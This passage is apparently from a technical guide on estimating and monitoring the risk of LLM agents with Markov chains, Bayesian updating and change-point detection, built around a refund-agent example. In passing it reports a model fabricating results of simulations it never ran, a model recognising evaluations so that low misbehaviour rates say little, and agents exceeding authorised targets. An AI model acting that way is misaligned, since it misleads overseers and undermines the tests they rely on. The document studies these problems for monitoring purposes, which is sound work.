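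The operator must also decide how far ahead to look. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models an agent built on Claude Sonnet with five risk levels, which depend on the data it has read, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The model has no state for a finished task, so every run eventually reaches a violation with probability 1. The refund chain would also give a probability of 1 if each finished run led straight into another. *SafetyDrift* therefore calculates the probability of a violation within the next five steps by applying the table of moves five times.

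They fitted separate chains for four kinds of task. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance was below 5% at every risk level. On 72 held-out runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%.

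Most of this success could come from knowing the kind of task. Across the 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 technical runs. Flagging only the communication and data-handling runs, before the agent took a step, would catch 97% of violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The labels are also crude, because they can count an email sent after the agent has read sensitive data as a violation even if the agent removed that data first. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that following the agent from state to state improves detection.

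### How many traces the calculation needs

Wang and Wei used 30 traces per task or scenario, far fewer than they would need for 95% confidence that ProbGuard's calculated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. For household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces for a strong guarantee that covers a whole class of questions about the agent's behaviour, including ones the operator thinks of later. A weaker guarantee that covers only the probability of reaching the unsafe state takes 185 to 1,016 traces. They chose 30 to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with realistic amounts of data. The experiments can answer that question, but they don't establish that a calculated 86% is close to the true figure.

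The requirements vary so much because some models magnify small errors. In the refund formula, f is h multiplied by the expected number of actions, 1 / (1 − r − 0.05v). With the usual probabilities, the expected number is 1.17, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in h changes f by about 0.12 points. If the agent returned to planning after 99% of its actions, it would take 100 actions per run on average, and the same error would change f by 10 points.

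A state that the system almost never leaves has the same effect. Suppose a state leads to failure with probability 0.0001 and to a safe ending with probability 0.0001, and otherwise the system stays in it. Half of all runs then end in failure. If the operator underestimates the first probability by 0.00005, the calculated risk drops from 50% to 33%.

The driving models are of this kind, because they take ten steps a second and the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and Wei calculate magnification factors between 1 and 481 for the household models, and between 10 million and 100 million for the driving models. The data needed for the strong guarantee grows with the square of this factor, which makes that guarantee impractical for driving. For the driving models, they accepted the weaker guarantee and used raw frequencies instead of smoothed ones.

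An accuracy of 10 percentage points would also be useless for the refund agent, whose risk is 0.23%. An accuracy of 0.1 points would take about 22,000 runs, according to the formula behind the weaker guarantee. Both guarantees cover only sampling error, and neither applies if the states leave out something that affects the agent's behaviour.

### A Bayesian network for several agents

ProbGuard estimates risk from what happened after similar situations in earlier runs. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) instead uses the language model's confidence in the current run. The monitored system has four agents that prepare insurance data, build a model of claims, review the work and explain the result. For each agent, the monitor averages the log-probabilities of the words it produced, then uses earlier validation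 runs to convert the average into a probability of success. A Bayesian network, which represents how the steps depend on each other, combines these probabilities. The workflow can succeed only if the claims model, its review and its explanation are all sound. In one example, most steps had around 80% confidence, but the whole workflow had only 55%.

The researchers ran the system with three small language models, first on normal data and then on 20 datasets with deliberate faults. Llama 2 had the highest average confidence on normal data, at 73%, but detected only 45% of the faults. Qwen2.5's average confidence was 60%, and it detected 90%. The faults hardly affected average confidence, which stayed at 73% for Llama 2 and fell to 58% for Qwen2.5. When they added heavy errors to the claim counts, Qwen2.5's confidence was 61%, slightly higher than on normal data, so an alarm based on confidence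 would have missed those errors.

The network can show which agent contributes most to the doubt about a result, which helps in deciding what a person should check. But it has no loops, and if the reviewer sends work back, only the final accepted version counts. An agent that succeeded on its fifth attempt would look the same as one that succeeded on its first if the final outputs had the same confidence.

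## Updating the probabilities with new observations

Each action the agent takes after the operator has built the model is new evidence about the probabilities in the table. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the old, which for a Markov chain mostly means adding the new counts to the old ones. Keeping the old counts matters because a rare failure may take thousands of actions to appear even once.

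### Adding new counts to old ones

Let p be the probability that one of the refund agent's actions is an unauthorised refund. The usual prior for p is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). If the agent makes k unauthorised refunds in n actions, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of these two expressions. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters α + k and β + n − k. Statisticians call a prior that keeps its form after updating conjugate.

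The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β), so α acts as a number of imaginary failures and α + β as a number of imaginary actions. That total is the prior's strength, n₀. After the update, the mean is

(α + k)/(n₀ + n) = n₀/(n₀ + n) × prior guess + n/(n₀ + n) × observed frequency

This is a weighted average of what the operator believed before and what the logs contain.

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) works through an example with a very weak prior. One agent analyses documents for another that researches topics. The prior chance of success is 0.7, with a strength equivalent to two observations. Two successes raise the estimate to 0.85, and one failure then lowers it to 0.68. After eight successes in nine attempts, the estimate is 0.855, and the data make up 82% of the weight. With a prior strength of 200, the same nine attempts would have moved the estimate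 from 0.7 to 0.708.

The matching prior for a whole row of the chain is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one imaginary count for each possible move. The update adds the observed counts to the imaginary ones. Because the next move depends only on the present state, each row can have its own prior and be updated separately. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) updates the rows of its chain in this way.

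The earlier 1,000 logged actions can serve as the prior for the refund agent's acting row. The agent then takes 5,000 more actions in deployment.

| Move from acting | Prior count | New count | Posterior count | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 900 | 4,500 | 5,400 | 90% |
| Planning | 98 | 496 | 594 | 9.9% |
| Unauthorised refund | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.1% |

The prior guess for an unauthorised refund was 0.2% and the new frequency is 0.08%. The new data have five times the weight, so the average is 0.1%. Putting the new row into the earlier formula gives

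f = 0.001 / (1 − 0.099 − 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.00117

or about 0.12% per run, half the earlier 0.23%.

With four possible moves, add-one smoothing is equivalent to using a Dirichlet prior of strength four that gives an unauthorised refund a probability of 25%. That is far too high for a refund agent, which is why the estimate was still 2.9% after 30 actions without a failure. An operator who knows that such refunds are rare can keep the strength at four and lower the prior probability to 0.2%. After the same 30 actions, the estimate is then (4 × 0.002)/(4 + 30), or about 0.02%.

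### Rates per unit of time

Some events depend on time rather than on the number of actions the agent takes. For example, a payment system may go down several times a week whether or not the agent is using it. Continuous-time Markov chains model such events by giving each transition a rate per hour or day instead of a probability per step.

The conjugate prior for a rate is the Gamma distribution. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, derive the update as a weighted average in which the prior counts as a period of imaginary observation. If the prior guess is λ₀ and its strength is a time t₀, then after n events in a time t the new estimate is

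(t₀λ₀ + n)/(t₀ + t)

If the operator expects 0.5 outages a day and gives that guess the same weight as ten days of records, the guess counts as 5 outages in 10 days. If the operator then records 12 outages in 30 days, the updated estimate is (5 + 12)/(10 + 30), or 0.425 a day. The observed rate of 0.4 gets three quarters of the weight because it covers 30 of the 40 days.

### How uncertain the calculated risk is

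The posterior for the refund agent's risk per action is a Beta distribution with 6 failures and 5,994 other actions. Its 95% credible interval runs from 0.037% to 0.194%. Each run contains 1.17 actions on average, so if the operator holds the other transitions fixed, the risk per run is between roughly 0.04% and 0.23%, or 0.4 to 2.3 expected unauthorised refunds per 1,000 runs. The estimated risk per run has halved since the first 1,000 actions, but the old estimate of 0.23% is still at the upper edge of the interval.

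A program can include the uncertainty in every transition by drawing a complete set of rows from their posteriors, solving the chain, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the answers form a credible interval for the risk. The same draws give the probability that the agent meets a requirement. For example, about 94% of draws from the acting row fall below a limit of 0.2% per run.

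*Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2017) first finds all the parameter values that satisfy the requirement, then uses them to calculate this kind of confidence and to decide which data to collect next. For the refund agent, more data on returns to planning would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty about the risk comes from the six failures. The 95% interval for the probability of returning to planning runs from 9.2% to 10.7%, and across that whole interval the risk per run varies only between 0.116% and 0.118%.

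Sampling also corrects an error that arises when the operator solves the chain only once, using average probabilities. If an agent's chance of acting again after each action is equally likely to be 90% or 98%, it takes an average of 10 actions per run in the first case and 50 in the second, so the expected number is 30. Using the average chance of 94% gives fewer than 17 actions, which would underestimate the risk by almost half. The error is negligible for the refund agent, which rarely loops.

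*Measuring the Unmeasurable* found wide intervals even for ordinary transitions. On controlled traces patterned on seven agent frameworks, the median width of a 95% interval was about 11 percentage points, and the widest was 34. Le and colleagues compared these Dirichlet intervals with those from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of whole traces from the log, allowing repeats, and refits the chain to each set. The two methods agreed to within about one percentage point at the median. They could differ more on real logs if actions within a run influence each other, because the Dirichlet rule counts every action as separate evidence.

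An interval Markov chain is an alternative to sampling that gives each transition a range of probabilities. In *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025), it represents all ordinary chains whose probabilities lie within the ranges, and its result is the lowest and highest probability of reaching the target among those chains. The refund agent's ranges could be 0.037% to 0.194% for unauthorised refunds, 9.2% to 10.7% for returns to planning, and 4% to 6% for work that verification sends back. The risk per run is then between 0.042% and 0.231%.

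These bounds hold for every combination of values within the ranges, but the ranges may miss the true values. If each range has a 95% chance of containing its true value, the chance that all three do could be as low as 85%. An operator who wants at least a 95% chance that the final bounds are correct needs wider ranges, each with about a 98.3% chance of containing its true value.

Ranges that start at zero cause a further difficulty, because a move may be possible in some of the chains and impossible in others. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that such models need a more complicated method for checking complex properties. Credible intervals that leave out both tails of a Beta posterior avoid this difficulty, because their lower end is always above zero.

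### When experts disagree about the prior

Experts may disagree about the prior guess or its strength. Zhao and colleagues therefore update a whole range of priors and keep the lowest and highest results. Suppose the guesses for the refund agent run from 0.1% to 0.3% per action, and the strengths from 500 to 2,000. After the 5,000 new actions with four failures, the estimates run from 0.082% to 0.143%. The highest estimate was three times the lowest before the update and is now less than twice the lowest.

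This range is easy to mistake for a credible interval. *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a November 2026 paper on teams of language models, repeats its analysis with 32 different settings of the prior and warns that the resulting range of posterior means reflects only doubt about the prior and leaves out sampling uncertainty. For the refund agent, the credible interval from a single prior is already wider than the range of 0.082% to 0.143%, so reporting only that range would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

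Zhao and colleagues tried their method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the anchor chains of floating wind turbines. The robot must keep the probability of catastrophic damage below 5% and have enough energy to finish. After each failed cleaning attempt, it updates the failure rate, recalculates the ranges and decides whether to try again. At the third anchor chain, all eight plans initially met the requirements. The first failure ruled out one plan and the second ruled out two more. The robot succeeded on its third attempt, using one of the remaining five. For damage that has never happened, the method uses a separate, more cautious estimator.

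### KAMI: updating the model of a running system

Epifani and colleagues proposed the KAMI framework in 2009 to keep a model up to date after deployment. Gerasimou and Zhao credit KAMI with introducing Bayesian learning of a Markov chain's probabilities. If the updated chain no longer meets a requirement, KAMI can trigger a recovery action or a configuration change.

Such a system can warn of a violation before the requirement fails in practice. In the medical-assistance example, patients can also request alarms, but the requirement covers only alarms that follow an analysis. If several patient-requested alarms fail, the estimated failure rate of the alarm service rises, and the requirement may no longer hold in the model. Calinescu and colleagues call this a predicted violation. If the failed alarms follow an analysis, the violation is detected rather than predicted.

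How soon the system reacts depends heavily on the prior's strength. In the medical example, the prior guess for the alarm service's failure rate is 4%, and the requirement is violated above about 4.17%. After 6 failures in 100 new calls, a prior of strength 500 gives an estimate of 4.33%, so the system would switch to another provider. A prior of strength 5,000 gives 4.04%, so it would not switch. Even the 4.33% estimate is weak grounds for switching, because the true rate is only slightly more likely to be above the limit than below it. Requiring 90% confidence, for example, would cause fewer needless switches but make the system react later.

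In the web-service simulations of KAMI, the researchers specified the chain's states, and the simulations showed that updating works when those states are right. The basic rule also gives old and new observations equal weight, but later versions discount older data, as the dressing robot studied by Rafiq and colleagues does.

### EPIK: priors from what people can observe

KAMI needs a prior for each uncertain transition, which experts may find hard to supply. Someone who has run a fruit-picking robot for a year probably knows how often its missions succeed and how long they take, but may not know how often it tries again after missing a fruit. EPIK, which Gerasimou and Zhao presented at the ASE conference in October 2026, derives priors for individual transitions from what experts know about whole missions. It runs before deployment, and its priors can then be used in a system such as KAMI.

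In their example, the robot moves into position with a success rate of 90% and then tries to pick the fruit. Let x be the probability that picking fails and y the probability that the robot then tries again. Parametric model checking gives the probability of success as

0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

A success rate of 80% is not enough to determine both the miss rate x and the retry rate y. It fits a robot that misses 20% of the time and retries after 56% of misses, but also one that misses 30% of the time and retries after 79%. The mean duration provides a second equation. Positioning takes one second, picking takes two, and deciding what to do after a miss takes three, so the mean duration is (2.8 + 2.7x)/(1 − 0.9xy) seconds. If experts also report an average of 4.75 seconds, the two equations give a miss rate of about 32% and a retry rate of about 81%. The operator can then calculate quantities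 nobody recorded, such as the energy used per mission.

EPIK does this with distributions instead of single numbers. It turns the experts' 200 missions into a Beta distribution for the success rate and a Gamma distribution for the duration. A genetic algorithm generates candidate priors for x and y, draws samples from them, and puts the samples through the formulas. It scores each candidate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distributions and the experts', which is zero for a perfect match. It returns a set of priors for which improving the match on either success or duration would worsen the match on the other. EPIK then uses the quantity of interest to choose among them. A cautious operator would pick the prior that predicts the highest energy use.

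Gerasimou and Zhao first tested a version in which only the retry probability was unknown. In this version, a success rate of 80% implied a mean duration of 4.584 seconds and an energy use of 2.755 units. Across 30 repetitions, the average estimates differed from these values by less than 0.004. The researchers had calculated these values from the same model, so the test shows that the search works, but not that a real robot would use that much energy.

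When success and duration were both targets, the total divergence was 0.08 for one unknown transition and about 0.27 for two or three. It rose further when the experts' statements contradicted each other. Gerasimou and Zhao suggest treating a large remaining divergence as a warning that the experts need to reconcile their accounts.

Three of the priors that EPIK found for the retry probability have means of 77%, 83% and 85%. Their strengths are only about 10 to 14, even though the experts drew on 200 missions. The success rate depends only weakly on the retry probability, so even many missions provide little information about retries. An operator who gave the retry prior a strength of 200 would greatly overstate the experts' knowledge.

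The second case study was a currency-trading system. In one mode it watches the market and places trades automatically, and in the other it assesses a country's economic outlook before the trader places an order. Again, one to three transitions were unknown. Trying every combination of prior settings to two decimal places would have taken 10⁸ to 10²⁴ evaluations, while EPIK used 2,000. Across both systems, two standard genetic algorithms, NSGA-II and SPEA2, performed about equally well, and a third search method, CMA-ES, was clearly worse on every version. Deriving the formulas took from a few seconds to about eight minutes.

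EPIK could help an operator who has a refund agent's old accounts but no step-by-step logs. Suppose the accounts show 12 unauthorised refunds in 5,000 runs (0.24%), and billing records show 1.17 calls to the payment tool per run. Dividing 0.24% by 1.17 gives a prior estimate of about 0.21% per call. If the accountants missed half of the unauthorised refunds, this prior would be half what it should be, and Gerasimou and Zhao stress that EPIK can't correct biased knowledge or a wrong model structure.

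### Priors from pre-deployment tests

For a new agent, the only available counts may come from tests. These counts are most useful in the first days of deployment, when a single failure can change the estimate sharply. If the refund agent makes one unauthorised refund in its first 100 real actions, the raw frequency is 1%. With a prior of 2 failures in 1,000 test actions, the estimate is 3/1,100, or 0.27%. The second estimate is better as long as the tests resembled real use.

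A different mix of tasks is enough to make the prior misleading. Suppose the agent makes unauthorised refunds in 0.05% of actions on simple requests and 0.8% on disputed ones. A test with 80% simple requests would give an average rate of 0.2%. If half of the real requests are disputed, the actual rate is 0.43%, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The operator can avoid this error by keeping separate counts for each kind of task and weighting the results by the current operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* and *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* both do this.

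Reweighting does not help if the agent behaves better because it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the problem. In a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible, OpenAI reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The news site Transformer quoted a stronger conclusion from the independent evaluator Apollo Research, that given how often Astra recognised tests, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

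Tests can also make a prior too pessimistic. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and notes that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is probably closer to ordinary work. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A company switching its coding agent from Sol to Astra could halve its old failure rate as a first guess, but should give that guess little weight because its tasks and definition of failure will differ from OpenAI's.

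A large test record with no failures can be dangerous because it creates a strong prior, which makes the estimate slow to change. Suppose a refund agent passes 20,000 test actions without a failure, and the operator adds one imaginary failure to avoid a rate of zero. The prior estimate of the failure rate is then 0.005%. If the true rate in deployment is 0.2%, 5,000 real actions will include about ten failures, but the estimate will rise to only 11/25,000, or 0.044%. The agent would have to take about 19,000 real actions before the estimate reached half the true rate.

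Counting each test action as a tenth of a real one reduces the problem. The prior is then equivalent to 2,000 real actions with a tenth of a failure, and the same ten failures give an estimate of 0.14%. The choice of one-tenth reflects a judgement about how closely the test resembles deployment, so the operator should also try other values. If the estimate changes a lot between them, it still depends mainly on the test.

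### Why the arithmetic belongs in code

An analyst could give a language model the old risk estimate and the new logs and ask it for an updated figure. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well models do this kind of updating. In one task, a model had to pick the correct one of eight invented protein classes from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt contained the prior and all the probabilities needed for an exact answer. A second task, a game of twenty questions about animals, tested whether a model's updates were consistent with its own judgements.

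When the five models in the main test had to answer without reasoning first, their probabilities moved away from the correct ones after only a few observations. By the end, each model gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. The newer models often correctly identified the most likely protein but assigned it too much or too little probability. This kind of error would mislead an operator who compares a risk with a limit.

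Reasoning nearly eliminated the error in the simpler protein task, which has an exact formula. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic. In a harder version that required simulation, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results of simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

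Newer models may do better without tools, but there is little reason to rely on that for a refund agent, because updating its acting row takes only three additions and three divisions, which a short program does the same way every time. Filbry and colleagues also found that models often gave inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions in separate conversations, but did so much less often within a single conversation. They recommend keeping an explicit record of the current probabilities that carries over between conversations and that people can inspect. For a Markov chain, the table of prior and observed counts is such a record.

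## Noticing that the agent has changed and discarding old evidence

Adding new counts to old ones makes sense only if both describe the same agent. An update to the language model or to a tool can change the agent overnight, and applying Bayes' rule does not detect the change. The operator has to notice it, then discard enough old evidence to keep the risk model current without losing nearly all the evidence about rare failures.

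### What can change

A provider can alter a language model without changing the name customers use to call it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities each model gave for its first output token. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The yearly rate per endpoint ranged from zero at OpenAI, across 19 endpoints, to 2.2 at Fireworks. No provider gave them details of a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms.

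Changes to the machines that run a model can also change its behavior. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a model's answers to fixed prompts over time. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted model.

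Prompts can change by accident or through sabotage. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) of the chatbot Grok three times in 2025 while it was serving users on X.

The software around the model, often called the harness, changes fastest. It supplies the prompt, runs the tools and selects which of their results reach the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five coding-agent harnesses. It also tests 35 releases of one of them, Qwen Code, using the same language model and the same 50 programming tasks, with two attempts at each task. The success rate varied between 23% and 39% with no clear trend. Judging by how often the two attempts at a task disagreed, chance alone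 would spread the success rates of 35 identical releases over about 10 percentage points.

An agent's memory can also go out of date. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) found that agents failed more often to find the tools currently available when they were given summaries of their work with earlier versions of the toolset. Finally, users may bring different tasks. In the earlier example, a larger share of disputed requests raised the refund agent's risk per action from 0.2% to 0.43%, even though the agent had not changed.

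### Two measured cases

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reported what looks like a large silent change. An agent answered tasks using one of 11 prompting strategies, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a fixed strategy, and the agent then used the winning strategies more often. Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changed the strategies the agent later settled on for visual tasks. Zero means no effect, and Liu treats anything above 0.5 as strong. In May 2026, the average over eight repetitions was 1.18 and the lowest was 0.74. When Liu repeated the experiment in June with the same protocol and the same model name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, all eight repetitions gave exactly zero.

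The evidence doesn't establish Liu's conclusion that the model had changed silently. Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which may have altered what it served. On 27 June, five repetitions through a second reseller with the original settings averaged 1.25, so the effect was back. Eight exact zeros are also strange for an agent that picks strategies at random. A faulty connection that stopped the agent from learning could have produced them. The experiment measured GPT-4o's preferences between answers, not a failure rate. Even so, anyone relying on the May result through the first reseller would have been wrong in June, whatever the cause.

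Operators also replace the model on purpose. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the model. Three open-weight models received the same role description and the same memories of having refused to cut corners. Each model then faced 96 multiple-choice scenarios from 12 regulated fields and had to stand by its decision when challenged. The study comprised 5,760 runs, including repetitions and control conditions.

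Gemma 4 broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%. Moving the agent from Gemma to GLM would more than double its violation rate, while the rates for DeepSeek and GLM did not clearly differ. Restarting an agent on the same model changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is less certain, because its 95% interval starts at 0.1 percentage points and Kang and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

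Asking the agents would not have revealed any of this. Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and in every run it expressed a strong commitment to the rules. The models also still behaved differently when given the role description and memories, which raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two models.

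### How a stale model misleads

Suppose an update makes the refund agent much more hesitant, because its payment tool now often returns a message that the agent treats as a reason to plan again. The chance that any one action is an unauthorised refund stays at 0.2%. The operator pools 1,000 logged actions from each version.

| | Old version | New version | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting to verification | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
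| Acting to planning | 0.098 | 0.598 | 0.348 |
| Acting to unauthorised refund | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Expected actions per run | 1.17 | 2.62 | 1.61 |
| Risk per run | 0.23% | 0.52% | 0.32% |

The new version's risk is 0.002 / (1 − 0.598 − 0.05 × 0.40), or 0.52%. It has more than doubled because the agent acts more than twice as often in each run. The pooled model gives 0.32%, which is wrong for both versions. For the next 1,000 runs, the pooled model predicts 3.2 unauthorised refunds, but the true expected number is 5.2.

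The credible intervals make the pooled estimate look more reliable than it is. The pooled interval for the probability of returning to planning is about 33% to 37%, which excludes both the old version's 9.8% and the new version's 59.8%. For the risk per run, the 1,000 new actions alone give an interval of about 0.06% to 1.5%, and pooling narrows it to between 0.09% and 0.71%. With 100,000 actions from each version, the pooled interval would shrink to between 0.29% and 0.36% and exclude the true risk of both versions.

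A long history makes the problem worse. If the operator had 100,000 old actions and 1,000 new ones, the pooled risk estimate would still be 0.23%.

Between two releases of Qwen Code a day apart, the average number of tool calls per task rose from 7.28 to 10.59, while the success rate stayed at 26.0%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace the increase to rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool results, both of which had passed the project's automated tests. If every tool call carried the same small risk of damage, the risk per task would have risen by about 45%.

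### Ageing old observations

One remedy is to give each observation less weight as it gets older. Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq, in *Using Observation Ageing to Improve Markovian Model Learning in QoS Engineering*, introduced this for Markov chains, and Rafiq and colleagues use it in their dressing robot. After k observations of moves from a state, the estimated probability of a particular move is

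c/(c + k) × prior guess + k/(c + k) × (w₁x₁ + ... + wₖxₖ)/(w₁ + ... + wₖ)

Here c is the strength of the prior, and x is 1 if an observation was the move in question and 0 otherwise. The weight w of an observation is α^(−age), where α is at least 1. When α = 1, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary Bayesian update.

The operator of the refund agent could measure age in actions and set α to 1.002, so that an observation loses half its weight about every 350 actions. Calinescu, Rafiq and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Model Learning for Continual Verification of Non-Functional Properties*, derive how accurate such a weighted average is. With evenly spaced observations, it is as accurate as a plain average of (α + 1)/(α − 1) observations, here about 1,000. One thousand actions after the update, observations of the old version still have 14% of the weight. If the estimated hazard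 per action stayed at 0.2%, the calculated risk per run would be about 0.45%, much closer to the true 0.52% than the pooled estimate of 0.32%.

Ageing discounts evidence at a steady rate, but software updates are sudden, so it discounts old evidence too slowly just after an update and too quickly the rest of the time. Discounting too quickly does the most harm to estimates for rare transitions. With α at 1.002, each unauthorised refund immediately raises the estimated hazard by about 0.2 points, which is as much as the true rate, and the estimate then decays until the next such refund.

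The prior steadies the estimate only briefly, because its share in the formula shrinks as the total number of observations grows, and that total includes observations that have lost their weight. After 100,000 actions, a prior of strength 500 has only 0.5% of the weight, even though the rest of the estimate is based on roughly the last thousand actions. At a failure rate of 0.2%, there is a 14% chance that the next 1,000 actions contain no failures, and such a run would cut the estimate to about a seventh of its value. Comparing the prior's strength, c, with the sum of the weights instead of the total number of observations, k, would avoid this.

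In simulations, Calinescu and colleagues let the success rate of a component drop from 96% to 87% and later recover. A fast-forgetting version of their method detected the changes quickly, but its estimates fluctuated enough to risk false alarms. A slow-forgetting version gave smooth estimates but reacted late when observations came ten times a second. They conclude that no fixed setting suits every scenario, so their improved method adjusts α to the frequency of observations. With their settings, it has a constant memory of about 2,000 observations, enough for a 95% chance of being within five percentage points of the true value. That accuracy is fine for a success rate near 96% but useless for a hazard of 0.2%. By the same inequality, estimating that hazard to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 40,000 observations.

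### Sliding windows

A sliding window is simpler. The operator counts only the latest actions, for example the last 1,000. This assumes that the agent has behaved the same way throughout the window. After a sudden change, the estimate reflects both the old and new versions until new actions fill the window, after which the old version has no influence.

The window works well for common moves. With 1,000 actions, the operator can estimate the new chance of returning to planning, 59.8%, to within about three percentage points. But about one window in seven would contain no unauthorised refunds, and the risk estimated from raw frequencies would then be zero. When an old failure drops out of the window, the estimated risk falls even though the agent has done nothing new.

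A window length is also hard to choose for states that the agent rarely visits. If the agent hands a case to a clerk twice a day, a window of 1,000 visits to that state goes back more than a year, and a window of one month contains only about 60 visits.

### Detecting the moment of change

Change-point detection keeps all the evidence until there are signs of a change. The best-known method is CUSUM (cumulative sum). The operator picks a move to watch, its normal probability, and a changed probability worth detecting. For each observation, CUSUM divides the likelihood under the changed probability by the likelihood under the normal one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score. The score never drops below zero, and CUSUM raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

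To detect a rise in returns to planning from 9.8% to 59.8%, the operator keeps a running score, adding ln(0.598/0.098), or 1.81, for each return and subtracting 0.81 for any other move. While the agent behaves as before, the score falls by 0.55 per action on average and stays near zero. After the update, it rises by 0.76 per action on average. A threshold of 11.5 allows on average no more than about one false alarm in 100,000 actions, and the score reaches it about 16 actions, or roughly six runs, after the update. The chance of an unauthorised refund in those 16 actions is 3%, so the operator would very probably learn of the change before one occurred.

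The operator can't know the new probability in advance, but this matters little for large changes. A detector tuned for a rise to 20% would still detect this change after about 30 actions.

Detecting a change from the failures themselves takes far longer. If the hazard per action doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% and nothing else changed, a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would take roughly 4,000 actions to detect it. By then the agent would have issued about 16 unauthorised refunds.

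*Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a range of priors instead of a single normal value. Suppose experts put the probability of returning to planning at 8% to 12%, and their estimate is given the weight of 500 to 2,000 observed actions. After 1,000 actions at the expected rate of 9.8%, the range of estimates narrows to between 8.6% and 11.3%. If the observed rate is 59.8% instead, the range widens to between 25% and 44%, because weaker priors move further towards the data than stronger ones. The program waits for such widening before it runs the slower analysis, which estimates when the change happened and builds new priors from the later observations.

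The method can use either a fixed window or all observations since monitoring began. Using all observations can hide a change in the agent. After 10,000 normal actions and 100 from the new version, for example, the overall rate of returns is only 10.3%, which is within the experts' range, so the range doesn't widen.

Many agents have too many states to monitor individually. In simulated traffic-light control, *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) applies change detection to the average number of cars instead of to each transition. A detector for the refund agent could similarly track the average number of actions per run. Using fewer detectors also reduces false alarms, since 50 detectors would raise about 50 times as many as one.

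Standard CUSUM relies on a correct normal probability. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a method that controls false alarms over a range of possible normal values, and applies it to a two-state Markov chain. Every detector still has to trade off false alarms against delay, as Xie (2026) describes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. A detector tuned for one large jump can also miss a series of small changes. After a correct alarm, the operator has only a few observations of the new version to base estimates on.

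### Starting again at each version

When the operator knows that something has changed, it doesn't need to infer the change from the agent's behaviour. It can discard the old counts or discount them, as with the test actions earlier. If the operator counts each of the 1,000 old actions as a tenth of an action, the prior has a strength of 100. After 1,000 new actions, the calculated risk is 0.47%, compared with 0.32% from full pooling and 0.52% from a complete reset.

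The operator sets the discount on old evidence according to how similar they expect the two versions to be. They might keep nearly all of the evidence after correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, but almost none after replacing the language model. Small edits can still have large effects, and the discount is a guess until enough data has been collected on the new version.

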